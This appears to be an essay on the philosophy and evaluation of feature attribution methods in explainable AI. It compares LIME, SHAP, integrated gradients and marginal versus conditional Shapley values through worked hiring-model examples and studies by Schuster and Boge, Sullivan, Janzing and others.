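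Anyone can set a pixel to an exact value without changing the others, and the classifier's response is then fully determined. But the effect of darkening one pixel isn't very stable, because it depends on thousands of other pixels and may vanish if the bird in the picture moves slightly. The effect of changing a concept such as "wing pattern" is more likely to survive the move, but there are many ways to repaint a wing, and the classifier may respond differently to each. Words and tokens fall in between. We can delete "not" from a sentence precisely, but the effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

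Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs of birds into nine groups. They chose concepts as their variables, using 26 labelled attributes such as wing shape and throat colour. An algorithm that infers possible causes from patterns of correlation picked out wing shape and wing pattern most consistently. LIME and SHAP, applied to the same network, highlighted the bird but couldn't separate wing shape from wing pattern, because both occupy the same pixels.

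This is an advantage of concepts, although the evidence for the causal claims is indirect. No one changed the color of any wings to test its effect, and the algorithm depends on assumptions about how correlations reflect causes. It also requires that no attribute determines another, which is part of independent fixability. The approach worked in a simulation where Sani and colleagues knew the true causes. Circles and vertical bars caused the response, while rectangles only tended to appear with circles. Even when circles were left out of the list of variables, the algorithm correctly ruled out rectangles as a cause.

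Actual interventions on concepts raise the problem of total cholesterol again. Sani and colleagues describe a case in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This strongly suggests that skin colour affected the label, but the edit also changed the contrast between the hand and the thermometer, so a sceptic could ask which change made the difference.

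A sceptic can make the same objection to interpretability research, which tries to find the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour. Someone who claims that a particular attention head makes a model truthful has to decide what counts as truthfulness and what would count as changing only that. Causal methods rely on these decisions and cannot be used to check them. The sceptic argues that a person ultimately has to look at examples and judge whether the variable means what its name suggests.

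The premise is right, but it doesn't make the findings arbitrary. Once researchers have stated their variables and interventions, there is a fact about how the network responds, just as there was a fact about how the train would have run on the express track. Researchers can also gather evidence about which variables to choose. Rice argues that scientists mostly use the variables that their data and techniques make available, which is a good description of why so many attributions use pixels. Rice also warns against treating those variables as the best ones.

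Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. Their examples include sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more interpretable features. Independently trained autoencoders may produce different individual features, while the subspaces that the features span stay much the same. A feature that disappears when someone repeats the analysis is a doubtful unit of explanation, even if switching it off has a clear effect on the output.

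## Two other tests, agreement between methods and acceptable idealization

Scientists often check a result by trying to obtain it in another way. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this idea to explanations of AI models. They hold that we can trust an explanation only if different methods agree on it and each method is stable. They want such a test because we usually don't know the correct explanation and so can't compare an attribution with it.

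### Agreement and stability

The reasoning goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Models in population biology all simplify nature, but in different ways. If several of them lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

How much agreement between methods helps depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a model has ten features, and two methods each identify the most important one 60% of the time. When a method is wrong, it picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, both methods are right 36% of the time, and they agree on a wrong feature about 1.8% of the time. So when they agree, they are right 36/37.8, or about 95%, of the time. But if both methods always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and are still right only 60%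 of the time.

Schuster and Boge's first criterion, explanatory robustness, requires methods with the same goal to explain the same prediction in the same way. In simplified form, if $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ are the attributions that two methods give for the input $x$, then

$$d\big(A(x), B(x)\big) < \varepsilon$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the two lists are, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference we will tolerate, which depends on the context. The full version also converts one method's output into a form comparable with the other's, such as a heatmap made from Shapley values.

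Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they would have agreed whatever the model did. For example, two methods that always rank the first feature in the list highest will always agree on the top feature. Schuster and Boge therefore also require methods to give different explanations of clearly different predictions or models, with rare exceptions.

Under their second criterion, explanation method robustness, a single method should also explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. We should check each method's robustness first and compare only the methods that pass.

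Popular methods have trouble passing. In one experiment that Schuster and Boge cite, several kinds of saliency map looked very similar for trained networks and untrained networks with random weights, so the maps can't have revealed much about what the trained networks had learned. In another, adding a constant to the input data changed the saliency maps even though the network's predictions stayed the same.

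Stability can also favour one method where a contrast doesn't. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline (0,0), integrated gradients give all the credit to the feature with the smaller value, so the attribution is (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at the input (1.01, 1). All the credit moves from one feature to the other, although the inputs are almost identical and the output is 1 for both. The Shapley value gives each feature ½ in both cases. Anyone who cares about stability therefore has a reason to prefer the Shapley value here, although Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either method.

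However, a correct method can be unstable if the model itself changes abruptly. The gradient of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ also switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between these inputs. This switch is correct, because at (1, 1.01) a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output and a tiny increase in $x_2$ doesn't, while at (1.01, 1) the reverse is true. A method that gave the same gradient at both points would be stable, but it would be wrong for at least one of them.

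### What counts as the same goal

Schuster and Boge describe their position as a "strongly pluralist stance". They think different explanations can suit the same phenomenon, and the context determines which is preferable, so they require agreement only between methods with the same goal. Comparing a SHAP explanation of a whole model with a LIME explanation of one prediction, for example, makes no sense.

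Whether an attribution pluralist can accept the test depends on how finely we distinguish goals. Schuster and Boge's examples are broad, such as explaining how a system works overall or explaining an individual decision. If goals are this broad, SHAP and KernelSHAP have the same goal when they explain why $f_{male}$ recommends a particular man. They disagree about him, so we should trust neither. Schuster and Boge do treat disagreements between LIME and SHAP as failures to meet their criterion. A pluralist has to reject this verdict because it treats answers to different questions as competing answers to the same question.

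A narrow standard, such as the stricter version of Sarpong and Commey's test, counts methods as sharing a goal only when all their settings match. This removes the conflict, but comparing the methods can then reveal only arithmetic or sampling errors. Although finding such errors is useful, Levins's reasoning depends on methods prone to different kinds of error.

The test is most useful between these extremes. Suppose a borrower asks which feature would lower her credit score most if the bank replaced it with the average value. Occlusion makes each replacement and computes the new score, while a linear model fitted around her application estimates the results. If both methods rank income first, that is some evidence that income is the answer, and if they rank different features first, at least one is wrong. A pluralist has no reason to object, since both methods address the same question.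 But we can find such cases only by first stating the question, which the contrastive theory helps us do. Agreement then gives us evidence about the answer, which a contrast alone doesn't.

### When methods share an error

Schuster and Boge accept that several methods can agree and still all be wrong. One reason for concern is that methods with different names can amount to the same calculation. Sarpong and Commey collect several proofs of this. For example, in a network of ReLU units (a common type) without bias terms, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input, so agreement between the two adds no evidence that the scores are right.

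Different calculations can also agree because they obey a shared constraint. Integrated gradients and Shapley values must each sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. If a model has only one feature, this constraint alone fixes the score, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that the score can have the wrong sign for a small change to the input. Anyone who used the score to predict whether such a change would raise or lower the output could then reach the same wrong conclusion from either method.

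Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how well agreement between methods predicts the effects of interventions. Using features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the language model GPT-2 Small, they trained classifiers to tell whether a film review was positive. For a linear classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed perfectly, because in that case all three multiply a feature's weight by its distance from the baseline. For a small neural network that used 116 features, the methods could differ, but their rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80.

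Xie and Al-Moubayed then altered each feature in the language model and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The three methods' attributions had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the change. Their correlations with its direction were between −0.16 and −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects.

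This is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof, but it is weaker evidence that the methods shared an error. The attributions explained the classifier, while the interventions tested the language model, so all three methods may have been right about the classifier. It may have relied on features that have little effect on the language model's next word.

We can answer what-if questions about a model's inputs by changing the input and running the model, and the result is better evidence than any amount of agreement between methods. For these questions, Schuster and Boge are too pessimistic when they say that consistency is in general the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy. Agreement is more valuable when there are too many possible changes to try, or when nobody outside the company can run the model.

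### Explanations that make testable predictions

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, propose a stricter standard. An explanation derived from an attribution should make predictions that could turn out to be false. Otherwise it may be a "just so story", made up to fit the existing evidence.

Their example is the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave sailors a daily ration. But the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody understood why. One explanation of its successes was that any citrus juice would work, and another was that fresh lemons contain a particular substance. Lind's results fitted both explanations, but the failures of boiled lemon juice and West Indian limes fitted only the second. Chemists later identified the substance as vitamin C.

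Boge and Mosig take their account of such tests from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. A new result can rule out one explanation in favour of another if three conditions hold:

- Both explanations account for the evidence so far.
- The explanations are incompatible, or at least accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain.
- One explanation leads us to expect the new result, and the other leads us to expect its absence.

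The hiring model $f_{both}$ allows a simple test of this kind. Someone who saw only its actual recommendations could explain them by saying that it recommends anyone who lifts well, or that it recommends only men who lift well. Both explanations fit every applicant, because no woman in this population lifts well. They imply different outputs for a woman who does, and $f_{both}$ returns 0 for her, which rules out the first. KernelSHAP's scores for this model yield no prediction about her until someone specifies what the scores imply for other inputs.

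An interventionist would run the same test, since it shows what would happen if the applicant's sex were different. Boge and Mosig's proposal adds more when an explanation is about the world instead of the model. Suppose a network detects tumours in images of tissue, and a heatmap suggests that tumours have a certain chemical property. Altering the images would show only what the network responds to, and its training images may have been unusual. Boge and Mosig adopt a framework for medical imaging by Schuhmacher and colleagues, in which researchers combine the heatmap with their knowledge of the field to form a hypothesis, and then test it with new experiments.

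### Attributions as idealized models

Agreement and prediction test whether an explanation is accurate. One can also ask how accurate it needs to be. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that methods like LIME explain a complicated model with a simpler one that works differently and sometimes gives different outputs. They consider the result a rationalization that gives people a false sense of understanding.

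Fleisher (2022) replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that scientists learn a great deal from deliberately inaccurate models. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do interact, and the more accurate van der Waals equation allows for this. But at low pressure and high temperature, the interactions make so little difference that leaving them out helps us see what matters.

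Fleisher describes three benefits of idealization, which are also signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization and not just a mistake. Idealization can make a model simple enough to understand, show which factors make no difference, and set aside some real influences so that others stand out.

Biologists rely on the last of these to explain why vampire bats share blood with bats that have failed to feed. Their model treats the population as infinite and the bats as reproducing asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but leaving them out makes it easier to see how returning favours can benefit a bat in the long run.

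According to Fleisher, LIME has all three benefits. It gives people a simple linear equation, sets the influence of unimportant features to zero, and concentrates on small changes to the input. A loan applicant, for example, is more likely to manage a small rise in income than an enormous change in existing debts.

If attributions are idealizations, two of them might conflict without either being a failure. A pluralist already accepts some conflicting attributions as exact answers to different questions. The two scores for fertilizer in the model $3x - 2x^2$ are an example.

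Fleisher's account also allows inaccurate answers. The straight line between that model's outputs at 0 and 1 gives a gain of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, where the model's output is 1, but the line could still be a good idealization for someone who needs only the overall effect. An account that required accuracy would rule out the line as a description of the model.

Fleisher's 2022 paper treats the disagreement between LIME and SHAP as a reason to worry that these methods don't yet produce well-supported models. It doesn't claim that conflicting attributions can both be acceptable. The abstract of a later talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), is more hopeful, saying that ideas from the philosophy of science can "partially alleviate the disagreement problem". Fleisher's conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) holds that the right idealization depends on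 the model and the audience, which suggests one way this could work. A data scientist and a loan applicant could then have good reason to use different methods.

The comparison with science is weakest for scores of zero. Physicists know that real molecules interact, so nobody mistakes the ideal gas law for a discovery that molecules don't interact. A zero in an attribution looks like a finding. It could mean that the feature makes no difference, or that it makes a difference only when it changes a lot, which the method ignores. Fleisher counts both as benefits of idealization, but someone who sees only the scores can't tell which applies.

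### When a distortion deceives

In *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealization from deceptive 'explanations'"), Sullivan (2024) agrees that an inaccurate explanation can be a good one, but objects that Fleisher shows only what methods like LIME aim for, when we also need to know whether they succeed.

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To simplify the calculations, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, the model attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. According to the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory of idealization, modellers may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Molecular interactions meet this condition in a thin, hot gas, but the distance that road pollution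 travels affects how much of the total comes from roads.

Sullivan turns Strevens's theory into three possible rules for explanations of AI models:

- **Map:** the explanation model gives the same output as the original model for every input.
- **Elimination:** we can remove any features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, singly or together, and the original model's decision stays the same.
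- **Prob:** a rule such as map or elimination holds with a probability above some threshold.

We can try these on $f_{both}$ and the man who lifts well. SHAP gives his lifting 0.472 and his sex 0.028. Suppose the company reports only the top feature, and so treats his sex as irrelevant. The explanation model is then "recommend anyone who lifts well". It differs from $f_{both}$ only for a woman who lifts well, and no actual applicant is one. If we check the map rule on actual applicants alone, the explanation passes, even though $f_{both}$ would have rejected this man had he been a woman. Sullivan recognizes the general problem that an explanation model can reproduce all the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

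Elimination is better suited to finding such omissions, but $f_{both}$ can't run without a value for the applicant's sex. Sullivan doesn't specify what value should replace a removed feature, and the result depends on that value.

| Replacement for the man's sex | Chance that $f_{both}$ still recommends him | Elimination | Prob, with a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0 | Fails | Fails |
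| Sex of a random applicant | 0.9 | Fails | Passes |
| Sex of a random applicant who lifts well | 1 | Passes | Passes |

(The last column takes the probability in the prob rule to be the chance that the decision survives the replacement.)

SHAP fills in absent features as in the last row, so we would miss the omission if we tested its explanation with the same replacement. An interventionist has a good reason to use the first row, since $f_{both}$ accepts "female" as an input whatever the applicant's lifting ability.

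The rule needs to cover features together as well as singly. Otherwise it would accept the scores of 0 that occlusion gives both features in the model that recommends anyone who is male or a good lifter.

However, an explanation that treats nothing as irrelevant passes automatically. The full list of SHAP scores for $f_{both}$ passes this way, because 0.028 isn't zero. Elimination therefore detects explanations that leave out too much, but not those that include too much. To detect both, we would need to add Strevens's requirement that an explanation contain as few features as possible.

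Interventionists also evaluate explanations by changing a model's inputs, but they look at how many what-if questions an explanation can answer and how accurately. Sullivan's approach adds a way to decide which inaccuracies matter. A linear explanation may estimate many outputs badly and still satisfy elimination if every feature it leaves out is unimportant to the decision.

### The verdict on LIME and SHAP

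Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In one set of accuracy tests, even the best explanation method matched the original model's result only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. The methods could pass a probabilistic version of the rule with a low enough threshold, but Sullivan thinks even 0.8 may be too low for anyone who wants to know what caused a decision.

Sullivan knows of no experiment that directly tests elimination, but there is indirect evidence against both LIME and SHAP. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone can manipulate these methods so that their explanations hide the feature that matters most to the classifier. Such an explanation treats the feature as irrelevant, even though removing the feature would probably change some decisions.

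The failure on map is less serious than it sounds, because LIME tries to match the original model only near one input. Sullivan allows that local explanations may be a new kind of idealization with its own rules, but thinks someone must justify those rules before the methods can count as successful. The evidence about elimination is more worrying, because the elimination rule applies to individual decisions, which are what LIME and SHAP are supposed to explain.

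For Sullivan, an acceptable distortion also has to suit the purpose of the explanation. Treating Mr Jones's income and his years in the job as independent is harmless if the aim is to understand a model that treats them separately, but it can lead to bad advice if he has to change jobs to earn more.

Sullivan suggests that LIME and SHAP might do better as parts of a set. Chemists use both valence bond and molecular orbital models of molecules, despite their incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. A company could likewise use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual instances together. Using them together would also make the explanations harder to manipulate. An attack that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

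Sullivan acknowledges two problems with the proposal. It would need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and several explanations at once can confuse people. The approach may therefore suit engineers checking a model better than applicants who want to know why they were rejected.

This suggestion also draws on Levins, who argued that no single model can be as accurate and as general as we would like, which is a reason to keep several different models. Schuster and Boge use his idea about independent lies to cast doubt on methods that disagree. An engineer can follow both pieces of advice by looking for agreement only where the methods address the same question. If LIME and SHAP both rank income first but give it very different scores, the shared ranking is some support for income as the main factor. The difference in scores doesn't undermine that support, because LIME's score is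 the slope of a fitted line and SHAP's is a share of a difference in output.

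## Whether a feature the model ignores can deserve credit

The hiring model $f_{male}$ recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how much they can lift. Yet SHAP gives lifting half the credit for the model's recommendation of a man who lifts well. This is a hard case for attribution pluralism, because it isn't obvious what question about the model could have an answer that includes lifting.

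It also matters in practice. Merrick and Taly point out that the model's output depends only on sex, while the scores suggest that it uses both features equally. An auditor who relied on the scores would underestimate the discrimination.

### How correlation produces the score

SHAP is a conditional attribution, so it averages the output over applicants who share the present features. For $f_{male}$ and the applicant (1,1), these averages are

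$$v(\varnothing) = 0.9, \quad v(\text{male}) = 1, \quad v(\text{lifting}) = 1, \quad v(\text{both}) = 1$$

The third value is 1 because every applicant who lifts well is a man. Lifting therefore contributes 0.1 if SHAP adds it first and nothing if SHAP adds sex first, which averages to 0.05.

We can change this score without touching the model. Keep the share of men among all applicants at 90%, and let $p$ be the share of men among those who lift well. Then

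$$\phi_{\text{lifting}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p - 0.9) + (1 - 1)\big] = \frac{p - 0.9}{2}$$

In the original population, $p$ is 1 and the score is 0.05. If lifting is unrelated to sex, $p$ is 0.9 and the score is 0. If only 70% of the good lifters are men, the score is −0.10, so lifting well appears to count against a man the model would have recommended anyway. KernelSHAP, a marginal attribution, gives lifting 0 in all three populations.

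### The case that the score is false

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional attributions drop features in the wrong way. In their example, the function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two features are always equal, taking the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. At the input (1,1), a conditional attribution gives each feature ¼, while a marginal attribution gives $x_1$ the full ½ and $x_2$ nothing.

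Their argument separates the features of a person from the values in the model's input fields. Sex and lifting ability may be related among applicants, but a clerk can type any value into one field without affecting the other. Suppose we set the fields in $S$ to the applicant's values and let the rest vary as they normally do. The average output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big]$$

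where $\bar{S}$ contains the other fields. The right-hand side is the average that marginal attributions use. We don't need to know how sex and lifting influence each other in the world to calculate it, since the only causal fact involved is that the inputs determine the output.

Woodward's theory leads to the same conclusion. Each input field can be set independently of the others, and no change to the lifting field alters the output of $f_{male}$ for anyone. The 0.05 is therefore false if we read it as a claim about what the model's output depended on.

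SHAP gives credit to lifting, which the model ignores, without violating the theorem behind Shapley values. One of the theorem's conditions, Dummy, requires a score of zero for any player who never adds to the payoff. Janzing and colleagues explain that this condition applies to $v$ rather than to $f$, and lifting does add to $v$, which rises from 0.9 to 1 when SHAP adds lifting first. Merrick and Taly proved that marginal attributions never give credit to a feature the model ignores.

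Janzing and colleagues think the marginal calculation, which Lundberg and Lee had used only as an approximation, is the correct one, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by modelling the correlations between features made it worse. Practice is still divided. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal attributions by default, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional attributions as standard.

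### The case that it answers another question

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend marginal attributions for people who want to know how a particular model behaves, and conditional ones for people who want to learn about the data.

One of Chen and colleagues' models predicts whether a person will die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. It doesn't use body mass index (BMI). A marginal attribution gives BMI no credit, but a conditional one does because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. Including BMI in the conditional attribution also lowers the other features' scores. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect bias. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps features correlated with it, a conditional attribution can still give ethnicity a score. They acknowledge that a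 simple check for correlations could reveal the same thing.

They then tested both kinds of attribution on loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log odds of default. In a model of that kind, the marginal attribution of feature $i$ is

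$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the log odds fall when we replace the feature with its average. The experiment shows that marginal attributions answer the applicant's what-if question well, but not that they are better in general.

Conditional attributions did better than marginal ones in a biological example. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The gene it keeps may not be one that affects the response, so a gene that does can get a marginal score of zero. Conditional attributions spread the credit across the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40.

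The model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ shows how the spreading works. If each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the marginal scores of $x_2$ and $x_3$ at the input (1,1,1) are 2 and 3. If those two features also have a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8, their conditional scores are 2.4 and 2.6.

However, the biologists could have kept the marginal attribution and changed the model. An Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal scores. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Chen and colleagues themselves think being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

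### Information about the output

Suppose we have to guess what $f_{male}$ will return for an applicant we know nothing about. Our best guess is 0.9. If we learn that the applicant lifts well, we should raise it to 1, but if we already know that he is a man, learning that he lifts well should change nothing. The 0.05 correctly measures how much learning about his lifting would change our expectation of the output, averaged over the two orders in which we could learn his sex and how well he lifts.

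This isn't a causal question. Lifting is evidence about the output of $f_{male}$, as a low barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but it doesn't cause that output.

It is harder to say whether the question is contrastive. We contrast the applicant's output of 1 with the average of 0.9, but we don't compare his inputs with those of any other applicant or group. If we choose any single reference applicant and swap his lifting ability for that person's, the output of $f_{male}$ stays the same, so lifting scores 0. Averaging these zeros gives 0 whatever weights we use, so no choice of references could produce the 0.05. Conditional attributions generally can't be decomposed into single-reference attributions as marginal ones can.

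Philosophical theories of contrast give different answers. Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause, so it excludes lifting. Hitchcock's formula compares probabilities, and the probability of a recommendation rises from 0.9 to 1 when we learn that an applicant lifts well. But sex screens off lifting, just as air pressure screens off a barometer's reading from the storm, so lifting doesn't change the probability once we know the applicant's sex. SHAP still counts the order in which lifting comes first, and lifting's entire credit of 0.05 comes from that order.

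Van Fraassen could accept the score, since he lets context determine the relevance relation, and "is evidence for" is one such relation. But the same relation would make the barometer's needle part of an explanation of the storm. A pluralist can defend the 0.05 more easily by conceding that it doesn't answer a why-question and is only a reason to expect the recommendation. Such a reason can still be useful to someone who has to predict the model's behaviour from partial information.

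### Inputs that no applicant has

Defenders of conditional attributions object that calculating a marginal attribution means combining some features of one person with other features of another, which may produce a person who could not exist. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson 2022) describes an example from Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch. If we shuffle the pregnancy column of a medical dataset that also records sex, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. There were none in the training data, so these predictions may be erratic. Pregnancy can then look important even if it has nothing to do with the outcome.

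The hiring data let us work out how much damage this can do. Suppose a model matches $f_{male}$ on every actual applicant but returns some number $c$ for a woman who lifts well. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP's scores are then

$$\phi_{\text{male}} = 0.1 - 0.05c, \qquad \phi_{\text{lifting}} = 0.05c$$

If $c$ is 0, the model is $f_{male}$ and the scores are 0.10 and 0. If $c$ is 10, which is possible when a network's output has no upper limit, the scores are −0.4 and 0.5. Being male then seems to count against the applicant, but only because of how the model treats people who never apply. SHAP gives 0.05 and 0.05 whatever $c$ is.

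That immunity also prevents conditional attributions from distinguishing models that differ only outside the actual population. The model $f_{lift}$ ignores sex and recommends anyone who lifts well, and it matches $f_{both}$ on every actual applicant. SHAP gives both models a score of 0.028 for sex and 0.472 for lifting, because it evaluates them only on the actual population. KernelSHAP gives sex 0 in $f_{lift}$ and 0.05 in $f_{both}$. If a woman who lifts well applies next year, $f_{lift}$ will recommend her and $f_{both}$ will reject her, which an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know.

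It matters why an input is missing from the data. This sample has no woman who lifts well, but one may apply later. An applicant aged 30 who was born in 1950 could appear only through a typing error. Janzing and colleagues can correctly reply that the model's output for that input is still a fact about the model, but it has no bearing on decisions about real applicants. If such facts dominate a marginal attribution, the score is correct but nearly useless.

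People may not notice when an attribution method relies on impossible combinations of feature values. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one Shapley variant the clearest, even though it produces more of these combinations than KernelSHAP because it draws each absent feature separately, as QII does.

Since the two kinds of attribution agree when features are independent, Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. This would remove the conflict, but a rejected applicant might struggle to understand a score for a factor that mixes income, age and address.

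### Explaining the model or the world

Watson thinks the dispute between the two camps is "dissolved (rather than resolved)" once we ask what an explanation should be faithful to. Suppose a model diagnoses Jack, who has no symptoms, with a rare disease. If Jack suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, he is asking about the model, and Watson recommends a marginal measure. If his doctor trusts the diagnosis and wants to know what in Jack's body accounts for it, she is asking about the biological system, and Watson recommends a conditional measure.

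The recommendation for Jack is sound, but the one for the doctor needs more care, because Watson's conditional measures are of two kinds. A test of conditional independence checks whether a feature helps predict the outcome once we know all the others. Applied to the output of $f_{male}$, it would find lifting irrelevant, since sex alone determines that output. A conditional Shapley attribution also counts how much lifting helps predict the output when we don't know the applicant's sex. Watson's case for conditional tests therefore doesn't apply to the 0.05.

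A feature can also be informative about an outcome without causing it. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) compare how useful a feature is for prediction with what would happen if someone changed it. They measure the latter as

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome in the world rather than the model's output, and 1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean. In small simulated systems, the two came apart in both directions.

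| Role of the feature | High SHAP importance | Changing it changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Cause that works only through another listed feature | No | Yes |
| Effect of the outcome | Yes | No |
| Joint effect of the outcome and another feature | Yes | No |
| Linked to the outcome only by a listed common cause | No | No |

Flaxman and colleagues also compared SHAP's scores with the true effects in thousands of larger simulated systems. Across eight settings, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.64, and each feature's correlation with the outcome always matched the true effects at least as well. The SHAP scores came from a form of TreeSHAP that Merrick and Taly class as conditional, but Flaxman and colleagues report that the other variants they tried behaved similarly. A doctor who wants to know what causes a disease can't find out just by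 switching from marginal to conditional scores.

FADO is a neural network that estimates these effects from a table of data. It achieved correlations of 0.79 to 0.98, though on the kinds of system it had trained on. It did worse on data from a real marketing experiment, to which Flaxman and colleagues had added a column that copied the outcome with some noise. SHAP ranked that column first, which is reasonable for prediction. FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, when the true effect was zero.

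Flaxman and colleagues add that Janzing and colleagues' equation holds only if no feature causes another. This is right for effects in the world, where getting a degree may also raise someone's income. But it doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues, because they explicitly restrict their claim to input fields, where changing the degree doesn't change the income.

Under strict conditions, changing a model's inputs tells us about causes in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that changing a feature changes the model's prediction, on average, if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The proof assumes that the features include every relevant variable and no effects of the outcome, that the model has learned the exact probabilities, and that the correlations in the data faithfully reflect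 the causes. In their example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together. A model that sees only ice cream sales will predict more drownings when we raise the sales figure, but if hot weather were also a feature, raising it would make no difference. The copied column in the marketing data violates the condition that no feature be an effect of the outcome.

### Relevance as a matter of logic

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues argue more broadly that SHAP's scores can be wrong even when features are uncorrelated. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones, and therefore should not be trusted.

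Their standard comes from logic. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that we can read such an explanation as a rule, such as "if the applicant is male, recommend". A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. By this standard, lifting is irrelevant to $f_{male}$.

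Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a counterexample with two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. When $x_1$ is 0, it returns −0.5 if $x_2$ is 0 and 1.5 if $x_2$ is 1. The prediction to explain is the 1 at the input (1,1). Fixing $x_1$ guarantees this output, and fixing $x_2$ doesn't, so only $x_1$ is relevant. The average outputs are

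$$v(\varnothing) = 0.75, \quad v(x_1) = 1, \quad v(x_2) = 1.25, \quad v(x_1, x_2) = 1$$

Hence $x_1$, the only relevant feature, adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, so it scores 0. The irrelevant feature $x_2$ adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so it scores 0.25 and gets all the credit.

The features are independent, so marginal and conditional attributions agree on these scores. We can therefore break them down into comparisons with single references.

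| Reference | Its output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The zero for $x_1$ comes from two real effects that cancel out, so the critics are right to warn against reading it as "$x_1$ made no difference". But when $x_1$ is 0, changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2, so this model doesn't ignore $x_2$ in the way that $f_{male}$ ignores lifting. $x_2$ is irrelevant only in the sense that it can't affect the output while $x_1$ stays at 1.

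Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the choice of $v$ rather than the Shapley value itself. The repair, which Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) put to work in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, is to replace the average output with a test of whether the present features guarantee the prediction:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

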